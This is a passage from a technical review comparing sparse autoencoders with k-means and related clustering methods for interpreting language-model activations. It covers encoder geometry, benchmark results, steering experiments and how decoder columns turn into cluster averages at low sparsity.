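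An encoder can carry out the assignment step exactly even when the data has no clusters. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, without revealing any structure.

### What k-means would need

K-means assigns x to the nearest centroid. For centroids μ₁, …, μ_K,

‖x − μₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖²).

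The centroid nearest to x has the largest μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖², because the ‖x‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every centroid. An encoder with rows μₖ and biases −½‖μₖ‖² computes these values, and TopK with s = 1 selects the right cluster for every point.

To match the k-means reconstruction with the centroids as decoder columns, the active latent would have to equal 1, but it equals μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖². In the first section's example, with the vectors (2, 0), (0, −2) and (−2, 2) and the point (3, −1), the encoder sums are 4, 0 and −12. The SAE selects the first vector, as k-means does, but reconstructs the point as (8, 0) instead of (2, 0).

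It can come much closer. Multiply all the rows and biases by a small positive number λ and then add 1 to every bias, so that the sums become

1 + λ(μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖²).

Their order is unchanged, so every point keeps its cluster, while the output approaches 1 as λ shrinks. With λ = 0.01, the reconstruction in the example is (2.08, 0). At λ = 0 the output is exactly 1, but all the latents tie, so the assignment is lost. On bounded data, a TopK SAE with encoder biases can therefore approximate k-means arbitrarily closely. Training provides little incentive to keep the coefficient constant, because one fitted to each point always reconstructs the data at least as well. Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder has no biases of its own, so it can match the k-means boundaries only in special cases, such as when all the centroids are equally far from the decoder bias.

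### Power diagrams

Budd and colleagues describe the regions of any TopK encoder, for any s. Their starting point is the Voronoi diagram, which divides space into cells according to the nearest of several centres, as k-means does. A power diagram also gives each centre μₖ a weight αₖ, and x belongs to the centre with the smallest

‖x − μₖ‖² − αₖ.

The boundaries are still flat, but raising a centre's weight moves them away from that centre. On a line, the cells of centres at 0 and 2 meet at 1 if the weights are equal. Raising the weight of the centre at 2 by 8 moves the boundary to −1, so the centre at 0 is outside its own cell.

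In a power diagram of order s, each cell belongs to a set of s centres. A point lies in the cell of a set S if every centre in S has a smaller weighted distance than every centre outside it. Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK encoder, within which the same s latents stay active, form exactly such a diagram. For encoder rows wₖ and biases eₖ, the conversion is

μₖ = wₖ, αₖ = 2eₖ + ‖wₖ‖²,

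and in the other direction

wₖ = μₖ, eₖ = ½αₖ − ½‖μₖ‖².

Substituting the first pair into the weighted distance gives ‖x‖² − 2(wₖ·x + eₖ), so the s smallest weighted distances correspond to the s largest encoder sums.

By these formulas, the k-means encoder has weights of 0, and the transposed encoder for clustering by direction has weights of 1. Within each encoder the weights are all equal, so both produce ordinary Voronoi diagrams. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the cells which of the two clusterings an SAE performs; that depends on how the output varies within a cell. The centres are also not cluster averages, although Budd and colleagues call them centroids. Adding the same vector to every encoder row moves all the centres but leaves every cell unchanged, because it adds the same amount to all the sums.

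A diagram of order s can also be written as an ordinary power diagram with one centre for each set of s latents. Each centre is the average of the set's encoder rows, because the set with the s largest sums also has the largest average sum. Budd and colleagues correctly state that an ordinary power diagram with that many centres can't always be written as a diagram of order s, but their counterexample is wrong. The pairwise averages of (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0) are the corners of a regular hexagon, which they claim is impossible for four vectors in the plane (K = 4 and s = 2). There is a valid counterexample on a line. Suppose four latents are numbered in order of increasing slope of their encoder sums. Moving to the right, latent 4 never leaves the top two once it has entered, and latent 1 never returns once it has left. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} therefore can't both have a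 cell, so there are at most five cells, while an ordinary power diagram with six centres can have six.

### Clustering with local principal components

Within a region the active latents are fixed, so the reconstruction is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant). Budd and colleagues compare this with their "k-means autoencoder", whose encoder gives each region a one-hot label and whose decoder columns are the regions' averages. SAEs generalise it by letting the code vary within a region and by allowing more regions than latents, up to 2^K for ReLU and one for each set of s latents for TopK. This describes the general form of the function, but a standard TopK SAE can only approximate the k-means autoencoder, as shown above.

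For given regions, the most accurate autoencoder of this piecewise affine kind represents each point by its region's mean plus the point's deviation from that mean along a few directions. The best directions are the region's leading principal components, along which its points vary most. If each component in use adds a penalty λ to a point's error, the best autoencoder keeps exactly the components whose variance exceeds λ.

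This clustering with local principal component analysis (PCA) is at least as accurate as an SAE with the same regions and the same number of active latents, because each region has its own mean and directions, while an SAE builds every region from the same K columns and a single bias. The SAE's advantage is that a latent adds the same vector wherever it is active, whereas the first component in one region is unrelated to the first component in another. Budd and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy for interpretability.

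They illustrated the comparison with 100 points in the plane: 40 along a noisy horizontal line, 30 in a square and 30 along a noisy diagonal. TopK SAEs with s = 1 or 3 consistently had a lower error than k-means with three clusters, but a higher error than the same clusters with one principal component each. They take this as agreement with the theory, but the theorem compares autoencoders on the same regions, and these SAEs had 80 latents while k-means had only three clusters. K-means with 80 centroids for 100 points would also have had a very low error.

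The SAEs could even have had a lower error than local PCA. With 80 evenly spaced directions around the origin, every point is within 2.25° of the nearest one, which limits the mean squared error to about 0.005 at s = 1. Local PCA with one component per cluster has an error of about 0.016 from the square alone, if the square's points are spread evenly. The reported ranking must therefore reflect how well the SAEs were trained.

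### Two active latents

Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (1.2, 0.5). The transposed encoder computes d₁·x = 1.2 and d₂·x = 1.26. With s = 1 it keeps only the second value, and the squared error is 0.10. With s = 2 it keeps both, which gives the reconstruction

1.2d₁ + 1.26d₂ ≈ (2.21, 0.76),

with an error of 1.08. The two columns point in similar directions, so their coefficients count much of x twice. The best code, about (0.53, 0.83), has no error.

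If D_S contains the selected columns, the transposed encoder returns the coefficients D_Sᵀx, while least squares gives (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx. These agree for every x only if the selected columns are perpendicular. TopK can also select the wrong columns. With columns (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the point (1, 0, 0.5) has encoder sums of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. TopK with s = 2 keeps the first two columns, although the first and third would reproduce the point exactly.

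In the first section's example, the ReLU encoder was one gradient step from an all-zero code. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives JumpReLU and TopK encoders in the same way, as the first iteration of the proximal gradient method, which follows each gradient step with an operation that makes the code sparse. When s = 1, this first iteration reaches the best code. In the two-column example, a second iteration would lower the error from 1.08 to 0.69, and further iterations would bring it towards zero, but an SAE performs only the first.

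An SAE can compensate by learning encoder weights that differ from the decoder's. In the two-column example, the encoder rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) give the exact code for every point between d₁ and d₂. But a latent that can be active with different other latents may need a different encoder row for each, as the first latent did in the first section's example.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a linear map followed by a nonlinearity can't always produce the optimal sparse codes. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes such an encoder can produce and the optimal ones. The gap must be nonzero for data made from all combinations of up to s of K columns in p dimensions, where s ≥ 2 and p is smaller than K but large enough for the sparse codes to be recoverable. This is because the encoder's K sums depend on only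 p coordinates and can't vary as freely as the codes. The theorem doesn't cover s = 1, where the transposed encoder has no gap.

It doesn't determine how large the gap is. The same paper compared SAE encoders with more expressive ones, such as multilayer networks, in synthetic tests with 16 columns, eight dimensions and three active columns. It reports that the more expressive encoders produced substantially more accurate codes with little extra computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* adds that an encoder has no gap only if it is expressive enough and trained well enough. So even at s = 1, a trained encoder can fall short of the exact assignment.

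### When the number of active latents varies

In a TopK encoder, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' sums. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this relative activation. ReLU and JumpReLU use absolute activation, in which each latent is active wherever its own sum exceeds a threshold. That region is a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. A point can lie in several half-spaces or in none, so these encoders assign each point to a single cluster only if the half-spaces don't overlap on the data.

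Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can exactly pick out a group of points only if a flat boundary separates the group from all the other data. If three clusters on a line are centred at −2, 0 and 2, the middle cluster violates this condition, because any half-line that contains it also contains one of the others. The k-means encoder for these centres has sums −2x − 2, 0 and 2x − 2, so TopK with s = 1 selects the middle latent for every x between −1 and 1. Several ReLU latents together can isolate the middle cluster, but then the cluster corresponds to a combination of latents.

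Fixed thresholds also make the assignment depend on a point's length. In the two-column example, a JumpReLU encoder with both thresholds at 1.23 activates only the second latent for x, both for 2x, and neither for ½x. TopK with s = 1 activates only the second latent for all three. When exactly one latent is active, the transposed JumpReLU encoder gives the best coefficient for that column. A ReLU encoder with a negative bias as its threshold gives a coefficient that is too small by the size of the bias.

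*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each encoder therefore suits a particular arrangement of the data. It also introduces SpaDE, an SAE whose encoder measures distances.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | How clusters should be separated | Can clusters differ in dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A half-space | By flat boundaries | Yes |
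| TopK without encoder biases | Pyramids with their tip at the decoder bias | By angle | No |
| SpaDE | Polytopes near a learned point | By distance | Yes |

To test the separation column, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on six round clusters in the plane. The cluster centres were 60° apart around the origin, alternately 1 and 3 units from it. No straight line separates an inner cluster from the rest, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. They scored each latent against each cluster by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on exactly that cluster's points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one.

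TopK did somewhat poorly on both, but Hindupur and colleagues used only values of s from 4 to 64. With s = 1 and six columns pointing at the cluster centres, TopK would assign about 99.9% of the inner points correctly, since the nearest boundary is 3.4 standard deviations from an inner centre. Its poor performance is therefore not evidence against using TopK to cluster by direction.

A second experiment used five clusters, whose points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when s exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other SAEs could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. The exact threshold is uncertain because the experiment tested only powers of two for s. For the six-dimensional cluster, the nearest values tested were 4 and 8, and even local PCA with four components would explain only about two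 thirds of the variance.

SpaDE comes closest to k-means. Its latents have learned points wₖ, called prototypes, and its code consists of the nonnegative weights zₖ, summing to one, that minimise

Σₖ zₖ‖x − wₖ‖² + (1/2λ) Σₖ zₖ².

The first term is the weighted-distance error from the relaxation of k-means, which alone puts all the weight on the nearest prototype. The second term spreads the weight over several nearby prototypes. If the squared distance to the nearest prototype is smaller than all the others by at least 1/λ, the code is one-hot. When this holds for every point, the encoder carries out the k-means assignment, always outputting 1 for the assigned cluster, and the best decoder columns are the cluster averages. Codes that sum to one make the reconstruction a weighted average of the decoder columns, while standard SAE codes can extend it indefinitely along them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders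 Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes this general contrast as one between concepts as points and concepts as directions.

SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. It also had the highest F1 scores on DINOv2 activations for images from ten classes, including perfect scores for a few classes. These tests favour an encoder that clusters, since every point belonged to exactly one cluster or class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, and that latents may be active together in a different pattern when concepts overlap.

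## How well do clusters describe language-model activations compared with sparse autoencoders?

K-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, yet it explains most of the variance in the activations of small language models, though less than a good SAE does. In several tests of whether the learned vectors are interpretable or can steer a model's output, clusters do as well as SAE latents or better. Most of these results don't show whether the model represents a concept as a region of activation space or as a direction that it adds to others. The few relevant results suggest that an activation's cluster captures some variables but not others.

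### One cluster per activation

In early 2025, Stefan Heimersheim asked whether SAEs might fit well only because activations fall into clusters. If so, k-means should fit about as well. He tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. He used k-means to divide activations from layers 3 and 4 into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, then measured the fit on 100,000 held-out activations. K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. The basic SAEs did about as well, while the better ones often explained more than 90%.

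His first figures were more favourable to k-means. They put it at up to 90%, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. But the comparison mixed two definitions of explained variance. For k-means he had used the conventional one,

1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. The published SAE figures instead took the ratio for each activation and averaged the ratios:

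1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²).

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose one activation in 100 has a squared distance of 1,000 from the mean and the method fits it perfectly, while the other 99 each have a squared distance of 1, of which the method explains half. The first formula gives 95.5% and the second gives 50.5%.

The corrected comparison uses the conventional definition throughout, so a few distant activations can still dominate it. Heimersheim's code includes activations from the first position of every text. In many language models, these activations are unusually large and nearly identical, so one centroid can account for them. If this is true of Pythia-70M, the figures for k-means and SAEs are both too high for typical tokens.

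Josh Engels found a smaller error in the variance formula. When he ran k-means on Pythia with his own code, it explained only about 60% of the variance. On GPT-2, his k-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, compared with about 95% for a TopK SAE with s = 32. In an earlier check, a TopK SAE with s = 4 did about as well as k-means.

Heimersheim also put the centroids into an SAE with one active latent, which subtracts the mean, scales each centroid to length one, and assigns activations as in clustering by direction. It fitted slightly better than ordinary k-means. The best SAE with s = 1 must fit at least as well as k-means with the same K, because it can also adjust the directions. Engels's SAE needed four active latents. If it had as many latents as there were clusters, this suggests that training stopped short of the best solution.

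A third variant removed the leading principal components, then clustered what remained. It did roughly as well as the basic SAEs. Its code for each activation combines a single cluster with coefficients on up to 500 principal components, which are the same for all activations, so it describes activations partly by directions.

### Why a good fit does not show that activations are clustered

K-means can explain much of the variance of data that have no clusters. For example, if points are spread evenly over a 14-dimensional cube, cutting every side in half gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells, the larger of the two numbers of clusters above. Within each cell, the variance along each side is a quarter of the original, so the cell averages explain 75% of the variance. With 4,096 clusters, a 12-dimensional cube gives the same figure. K-means might therefore explain 72% to 87% of the variance if activations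 filled about a dozen dimensions evenly.

To find out how much of the fit came from clusters, Heimersheim tried random data and tentatively found that the centroids explained 70% to 85% of the variance. He warned that he had not checked the code and that nobody should trust the result. It can't be right if the data were normally distributed with equal variance in all 512 dimensions. By a bound from information theory, K centroids can explain at most 1 − K^(−2/p) of the variance of such data in p dimensions, which is 3.7% for K = 16,384 and p = 512. Either the code had an error or the random data were concentrated in far fewer dimensions.

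A more informative baseline would be data drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These data would have the same dominant directions but no separate clusters. For example, if 80% of the variance lay along one direction, dividing that direction into 64 intervals would explain nearly all of that 80%, even without clusters. K-means is therefore evidence of clustering only to the extent that it fits the real activations better than it fits the baseline data.

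An SAE's code holds far more information than a cluster label, so the SAE's better fit is not evidence that activations are sums of directions. Identifying one of 3,072 clusters takes 11.6 bits, while identifying which 32 of 3,072 latents are active takes about 253 bits, not counting their coefficients. Heimersheim concluded that his result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

### Recognisable clusters

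A 2026 experiment tested whether a reader could make sense of clusters of activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The data were a million activations from layer 20, with the mean subtracted and each then scaled to length one. K-means sorted them into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048.

Many of the first 64 clusters had an obvious theme, such as adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical and abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense, such as a division of the verbs that put the forms "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

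In a further test, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick which of two sets of 20 text snippets came from a single cluster. The other set was a decoy, with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model chose correctly about 97% of the time for clusters, and about 79% of the time for the latents of an SAE with 65,536 latents. Its accuracy with 64 clusters was almost as high as with 2,048.

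The author offers an explanation based on how the snippets were chosen, which has little to do with the quality of the clusters. The judge saw the 20 highest-ranked examples in each group. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 examples, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. Each SAE latent had about 39, so the judge saw about half of them, including many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. But the figure of 39 comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents. If these are tokens, this ignores that each token activates several latents, and the real number of examples per latent would be higher. Drawing snippets from the same top percentage of every group would show how much this difference in sampling matters.

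A cluster can also score well on this test just because its snippets share a word. The 2,048 clusters included three for the word "in", which separated its uses after a verb, within medical text and at the start of a sentence. A judge can recognise 20 snippets as a group because they all highlight "in", without noticing what distinguishes them from the other two clusters.

To test whether centroids affect the model's behaviour, the author replaced the activation at a prompt's last token with one in the direction of a chosen centroid, at the original distance from the mean. The model normally continued a code prompt ending in "import java" with Java's standard libraries. With the centroid of a cluster for "org", it instead imported packages whose names begin with "org". With the centroid for full stops, it began a new sentence after a prompt that stopped mid-sentence after "was".

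There are only two examples, and both replaced the whole activation. An average "org" activation should have this effect whether "org" is a region or a sum of several directions that "org" tokens share.

### Cluster averages as concept detectors

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested clusters on standard benchmarks. The method centres the activations, scales them to length one, and goes through them once. Each activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it is within a threshold distance. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The threshold therefore determines K. Exemplars stay fixed because, when Rumbelow used running averages instead, some clusters often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

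The main test was AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts. A detector scores texts for each concept, and its AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Rumbelow chose the best region for each concept using 144 labelled texts and tested it on 72 others. The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B.

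| Detector | Vectors to choose from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a region | 5,796 | 0.937 |
| Exemplar of a region | 5,796 | 0.832 |
| SAE latent, chosen in the same way | 16,384 | 0.911 |
| Linear probe trained on the labelled texts | – | 0.946 |
| Word counts, trained on the labelled texts | – | 0.931 |

The region averages did better than the SAE latents, even though the benchmark's concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. They also took about a thousandth as many tokens to build. But word counts scored within 0.006 of the region averages, so a method can do well on this benchmark by responding to particular words.

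The result is also weak evidence about regions, because the detector doesn't check which region a token belongs to. It takes the largest cosine between the region's average and any token in the text, which treats the average as a direction. An earlier section showed that if activations are sums of independent features, the centred average of the points that use a feature already points along that feature. Cluster averages can therefore be good detectors even when activations are sums of features.

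Rumbelow tested how informative region membership is on its own by describing each text only by the fraction of its tokens in each region. Linear classifiers used these fractions to predict attributes such as sentiment or profession. With 203 regions from layer 12, they reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. These ratios overstate how much the regions capture, because guessing is also right some of the time. If half the texts in each task have the attribute, the regions provide about 62% and 80% of the full activations' improvement over guessing.

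The same 203 regions explained 53% of the variance when each activation was assigned to one region with a free coefficient. This is well below the results on Pythia and GPT-2, but those used many more regions.

Regions and SAE latents mostly pick out different tokens. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region average with the 100 that most strongly activated each latent of a public SAE. A match was strong if its F1 overlap score exceeded 0.5. About one in five of the 203 averages and one in nine of the 20,295 averages had a strong match among the SAE latents. Only 6.7% of the latents had a strong match among the 20,295 averages. Rumbelow cautions that low overlap doesn't prove that either method misses the other's concepts, since these may be spread over several vectors.

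Clusters, like SAEs, are unstable. Changing the order of the data changes the exemplars. Rumbelow scored each region from a single run, giving higher scores to regions with many members pointing in similar directions, and then paired the region averages from different runs. The average cosine between paired averages was about 0.8 for the highest-scoring fifth of regions and 0.6 for the lowest-scoring fifth, so the score partly predicts which regions will not recur.

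### Steering with neuron groups and with centroids

Steering is a stronger test than detection. Researchers change the activations while the model generates text and check whether the text moves towards a concept. Both semi-NMF and a method derived from k-means have done better than SAEs at steering.

Shafran and colleagues compared their semi-NMF of MLP neuron activations with two sets of SAEs and a supervised method called difference-in-means. The first set were large public SAEs trained on the output of the MLP blocks. The second were small SAEs trained on the same data as the semi-NMF, with the same K = 100. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation for sentences without a concept from the average for sentences with it.

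A language model first described each learned vector from the texts that used it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF vectors were closer to the fitting sentences, a share comparable to that of the large SAEs and higher than that of the small ones. The steering test amplified each vector or its negative at seven strengths while the steered model continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated the text for the concept and for fluency. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means.

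The small SAEs were a weak baseline. With only 100 latents per SAE, many latents were active too often or never active, and Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs to find usable settings. They did not test semi-NMF with 500 vectors or more, so its advantage may not hold at the sizes people use for SAEs.

The quality of the semi-NMF vectors did not depend on starting from k-means clusters. Ding and colleagues start the algorithm from k-means labels, but Shafran and colleagues used random starting values in their main experiments. When they compared the two, the detection and steering scores were similar. Starting from k-means mainly saved time, taking an average of 1,484 iterations instead of 3,325 with random values.

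Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, returned to clusters but gave each one its own directions. They used mixtures of factor analysers, which describe an activation in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary around it, and z contains ten coefficients, which can be positive or negative. This model is a probabilistic form of the clustering with local principal components from the last section. An activation can belong partly to several regions, and its weights are posterior probabilities, which semi-NMF codes are not. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues started from k-means centroids and trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

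Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Most regions in Gemma became narrow as K grew, while most in Llama stayed broad. A concept could also span several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

Steering with a centroid replaces x by (1 − α)x + αμₖ, which moves the activation part of the way to the centre of the region. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of public SAEs, and on Llama it was about a third higher, except at one layer. However, moving towards a centroid removes part of the original activation, while the SAE intervention only added a multiple of a decoder column. Prompting the model and a supervised steering method both scored higher than the centroids.

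Shafran, Ronen and colleagues also estimated how much of each reconstruction a person could interpret, weighting every term by its length. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs, but the criteria differed. People judged whether the local offset Wₖz placed an activation among similar ones, while a language model judged SAE latents by their published descriptions. The weighting also favours centroids. Unless the activations are centred first, every centroid includes the mean that all activations share, so one sensible label can account for most of the total length.

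Semi-NMF, which steers by adding directions, and the mixtures, which steer by moving towards regions, both outperform SAEs at steering. So the weakness of SAE latents at steering isn't evidence for regions over directions.

### Regions or sums of directions?

A concept could be a set of nearby activations, so that an activation's meaning depends on which region it falls in. It could also be a vector that the model can add to many different activations, with a similar effect each time. These views can be hard to distinguish because a hierarchy of clusters also involves addition. Each small cluster's centroid is a larger cluster's centroid plus an offset. If concepts are vectors that the model adds, the same offset should also recur in different parts of the space.

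Rumbelow built a small example in which concepts combine. Each of 300 prompts contained a number, a colour in brackets and then a different colour, as in "40 (blue) red", and Rumbelow recorded Gemma's activation at the last token. The method found three regions with a coarse threshold, one for each final colour, and six with a finer threshold, one for each ordered pair of colours. No region contained all the prompts with a given colour in brackets. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it had no region of its own but divided both the red region and the blue one.

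Any partition would divide combinations in this way, whatever the model does. The distances are more informative. With three regions, the nearest was always that of the final colour and the second nearest that of the colour in brackets. This is what one would expect if the activation were a large amount of one colour's vector plus a small amount of another's. The six region averages, taken before scaling to length one, would allow a stricter test. If the colours add, then

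[(blue) red − (yellow) red] + [(yellow) blue − (red) blue] + [(red) yellow − (blue) yellow] = 0,

because each colour enters once with a plus and once with a minus in each position. If each pair were simply a separate region, the sum could be anything. Rumbelow does not report this sum.

A benchmark of causal interventions tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a variable the model uses. Researchers replace this part with the corresponding part from another input and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The four variables are the continent, language and country associated with a place, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues tested the whole mixture of factor analysers on this benchmark and, for Gemma-2-2B, also tested the centroids alone.

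| Variable | PCA | SAE | Whole mixture | Centroids only | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

For the facts about places, the centroids did as well as the whole mixture, so knowing the region was enough. For the answer position, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. Activations in the same region can evidently correspond to different answers, which clusters alone would not distinguish.

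The other columns complicate the case for regions. PCA uses the same directions for all activations, yet it came close to the mixture on answer position and beat it on Llama-3.1-8B by 74.3 to 70.5, so this variable doesn't seem to need regions. The supervised method, which searches for one linear subspace that works for all activations, nearly matched the mixture on continents and beat it on the other three variables. Shared directions can therefore represent facts about places too. The centroids offer a way to find these variables without labels, although a supervised mask still chose which centroids to use. The mixtures also had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark's own data, while the SAE scores came from an earlier paper.

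Steering with neurons gives more direct evidence of addition. Shafran and colleagues found that the semi-NMF vectors for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had its own. They amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 Large after the unrelated prompt "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. The shared neurons thus had a separate effect, even on an activation that did not already represent a day. But the experiment used a single prompt, so it doesn't show that the effect is the same throughout the space.

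The trained mixtures have ten separate directions for each region, so comparing these directions could help show whether regions share them. If distant regions do, the mixture stores the same directions many times, and a common set of decoder columns would describe them with fewer vectors. If the directions change from one region to the next, an SAE would need separate latents for each region, which would behave more like cluster labels.

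## Do latents turn into cluster averages as fewer are allowed to be active?

With one active latent (s = 1), the best decoder columns are the leading singular directions of clusters. When enough latents can be active to cover every feature present in a data point, each column can represent a single feature. As s falls between these cases, columns should move from separate features towards averages of features that occur together. If no active latent is left for a feature, the SAE can still recover part of it by adding it to the columns of features that often occur with it. Experiments on synthetic data support this, but the evidence from language models is less direct.

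### Three measurable signs

Three quantities could reveal the change:

- The cosine between a column and the average of the examples that activate it, after subtracting the overall mean. It should rise towards 1.
- The overlap between latents, measured by the cosines between their decoder columns. It should rise, because averages that contain the same features resemble each other.
- The spread of a latent's activation sizes, measured by their standard deviation divided by their mean. It would be zero in k-means, where the coefficient is always 1.

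None of these is conclusive alone. The first is already 1 for features that occur independently, as an earlier section showed. The third, the spread, can even rise when it would be expected to fall. In the example with the points u, v and u + v, the first column has coefficients of 1 and 1 when s = 2, but 0.85 and 1.38 when s = 1, so the spread rises from 0 to 0.24. A small spread would distinguish k-means from clustering by direction, but a separate feature that always has the same strength would also produce a small spread.

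### Fewer active latents than features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran the most direct test in *Sparse but Wrong*, training SAEs on data with known features. In their smallest model, each data point was a sum of some of five perpendicular vectors, here called u and v₁ to v₄. Each vector was present in 40% of the points, so a point contained two on average. The feature u tended to occur with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. The SAEs had five latents and used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents, so s can be a fraction.

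At s = 2, the SAE learned the five vectors exactly. At s = 1.8, even when training started from the correct solution, the columns for v₁ to v₄ each gained some of u but none of one another. When u instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the columns gained a negative amount of u. Without any correlation, the columns did not mix. The mixing grew as s fell, and below 1.7 the columns hardly resembled the true features.

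Regression explains this pattern. Suppose that the SAE stopped using the latent for u, and that every feature has size 1 when present. When a regression leaves out a variable, the coefficients of the remaining variables absorb the part of it that those variables predict. With a correlation of 0.4, the column for vᵢ becomes vᵢ + 0.4u. The average of the points that contain vᵢ, minus the overall mean, is 0.6vᵢ + 0.24u, which has the same direction, so the column is exactly a centred average up to scale. A correlation of −0.4 gives vᵢ − 0.4u, and a correlation of zero leaves vᵢ unchanged. At s = 1.8 the SAE had to drop only about half of the uses of u, so the mixing should be weaker.

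In this calculation, the cosine between a column and its centred average rises only from 0.93 to 1. The cosine between two of the columns rises from 0 to 0.14, which is easier to detect because separate features would have no overlap.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, with too few active latents, the correct columns are not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose that for some points latent i is active and feature j is present, but the latent for j is not among the s largest. Tilting column i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on those points by about 2ε times the product of the two features' sizes. The error on all other points rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error.

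The theorem does not explain the negative mixing. It covers SAEs without biases, and because feature sizes are positive, it always favours a positive tilt, whatever the correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's remark that the tilt reverses for features that tend to exclude each other contradicts their own proof. The negative mixing probably arises from the decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The other columns then need to supply only the deviations from that average, which can have either sign.

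A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features per point. (The frequencies given for the features add up to about 9.9, so one of these numbers may be slightly off.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of s:

| Active latents, s | Learned columns |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every column mixes features, especially those for frequent features |
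| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many correct columns, but others mix features |

Mixing has different causes when s is below 11 and when it is above 11. At s = 5, mixing improves the fit, since the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct columns and the same limit had 4.88. Comparing SAEs by their error at a given s would therefore favour the wrong columns. At s = 18, the surplus latents allow additional solutions, much as dense codes do in semi-NMF. Only the mixing at low s is the averaging that the comparison with k-means predicts.

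The averages also persist once an SAE has learned them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at s = 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many columns remained mixed. When they instead lowered s from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

### Overlap in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, or how many are present at each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tracked the second sign, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder columns. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest when s was at its true value of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using many values of s.

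In both models, the overlap rose sharply once s fell well below about 200. The overlap is an average over about 537 million pairs of columns, so a few near-duplicates could hardly affect it. Many columns must have come to share components, which fits the prediction. The latents were most useful for predicting labels in more than 100 classification tasks when s was near 200.

Overlap can rise when s is too high as well as when it is too low. The curve for one layer of Gemma had a long, shallow minimum, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values of s that are clearly wrong. When they projected activations onto the columns at s = 750, the results suggested that s was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single right value.

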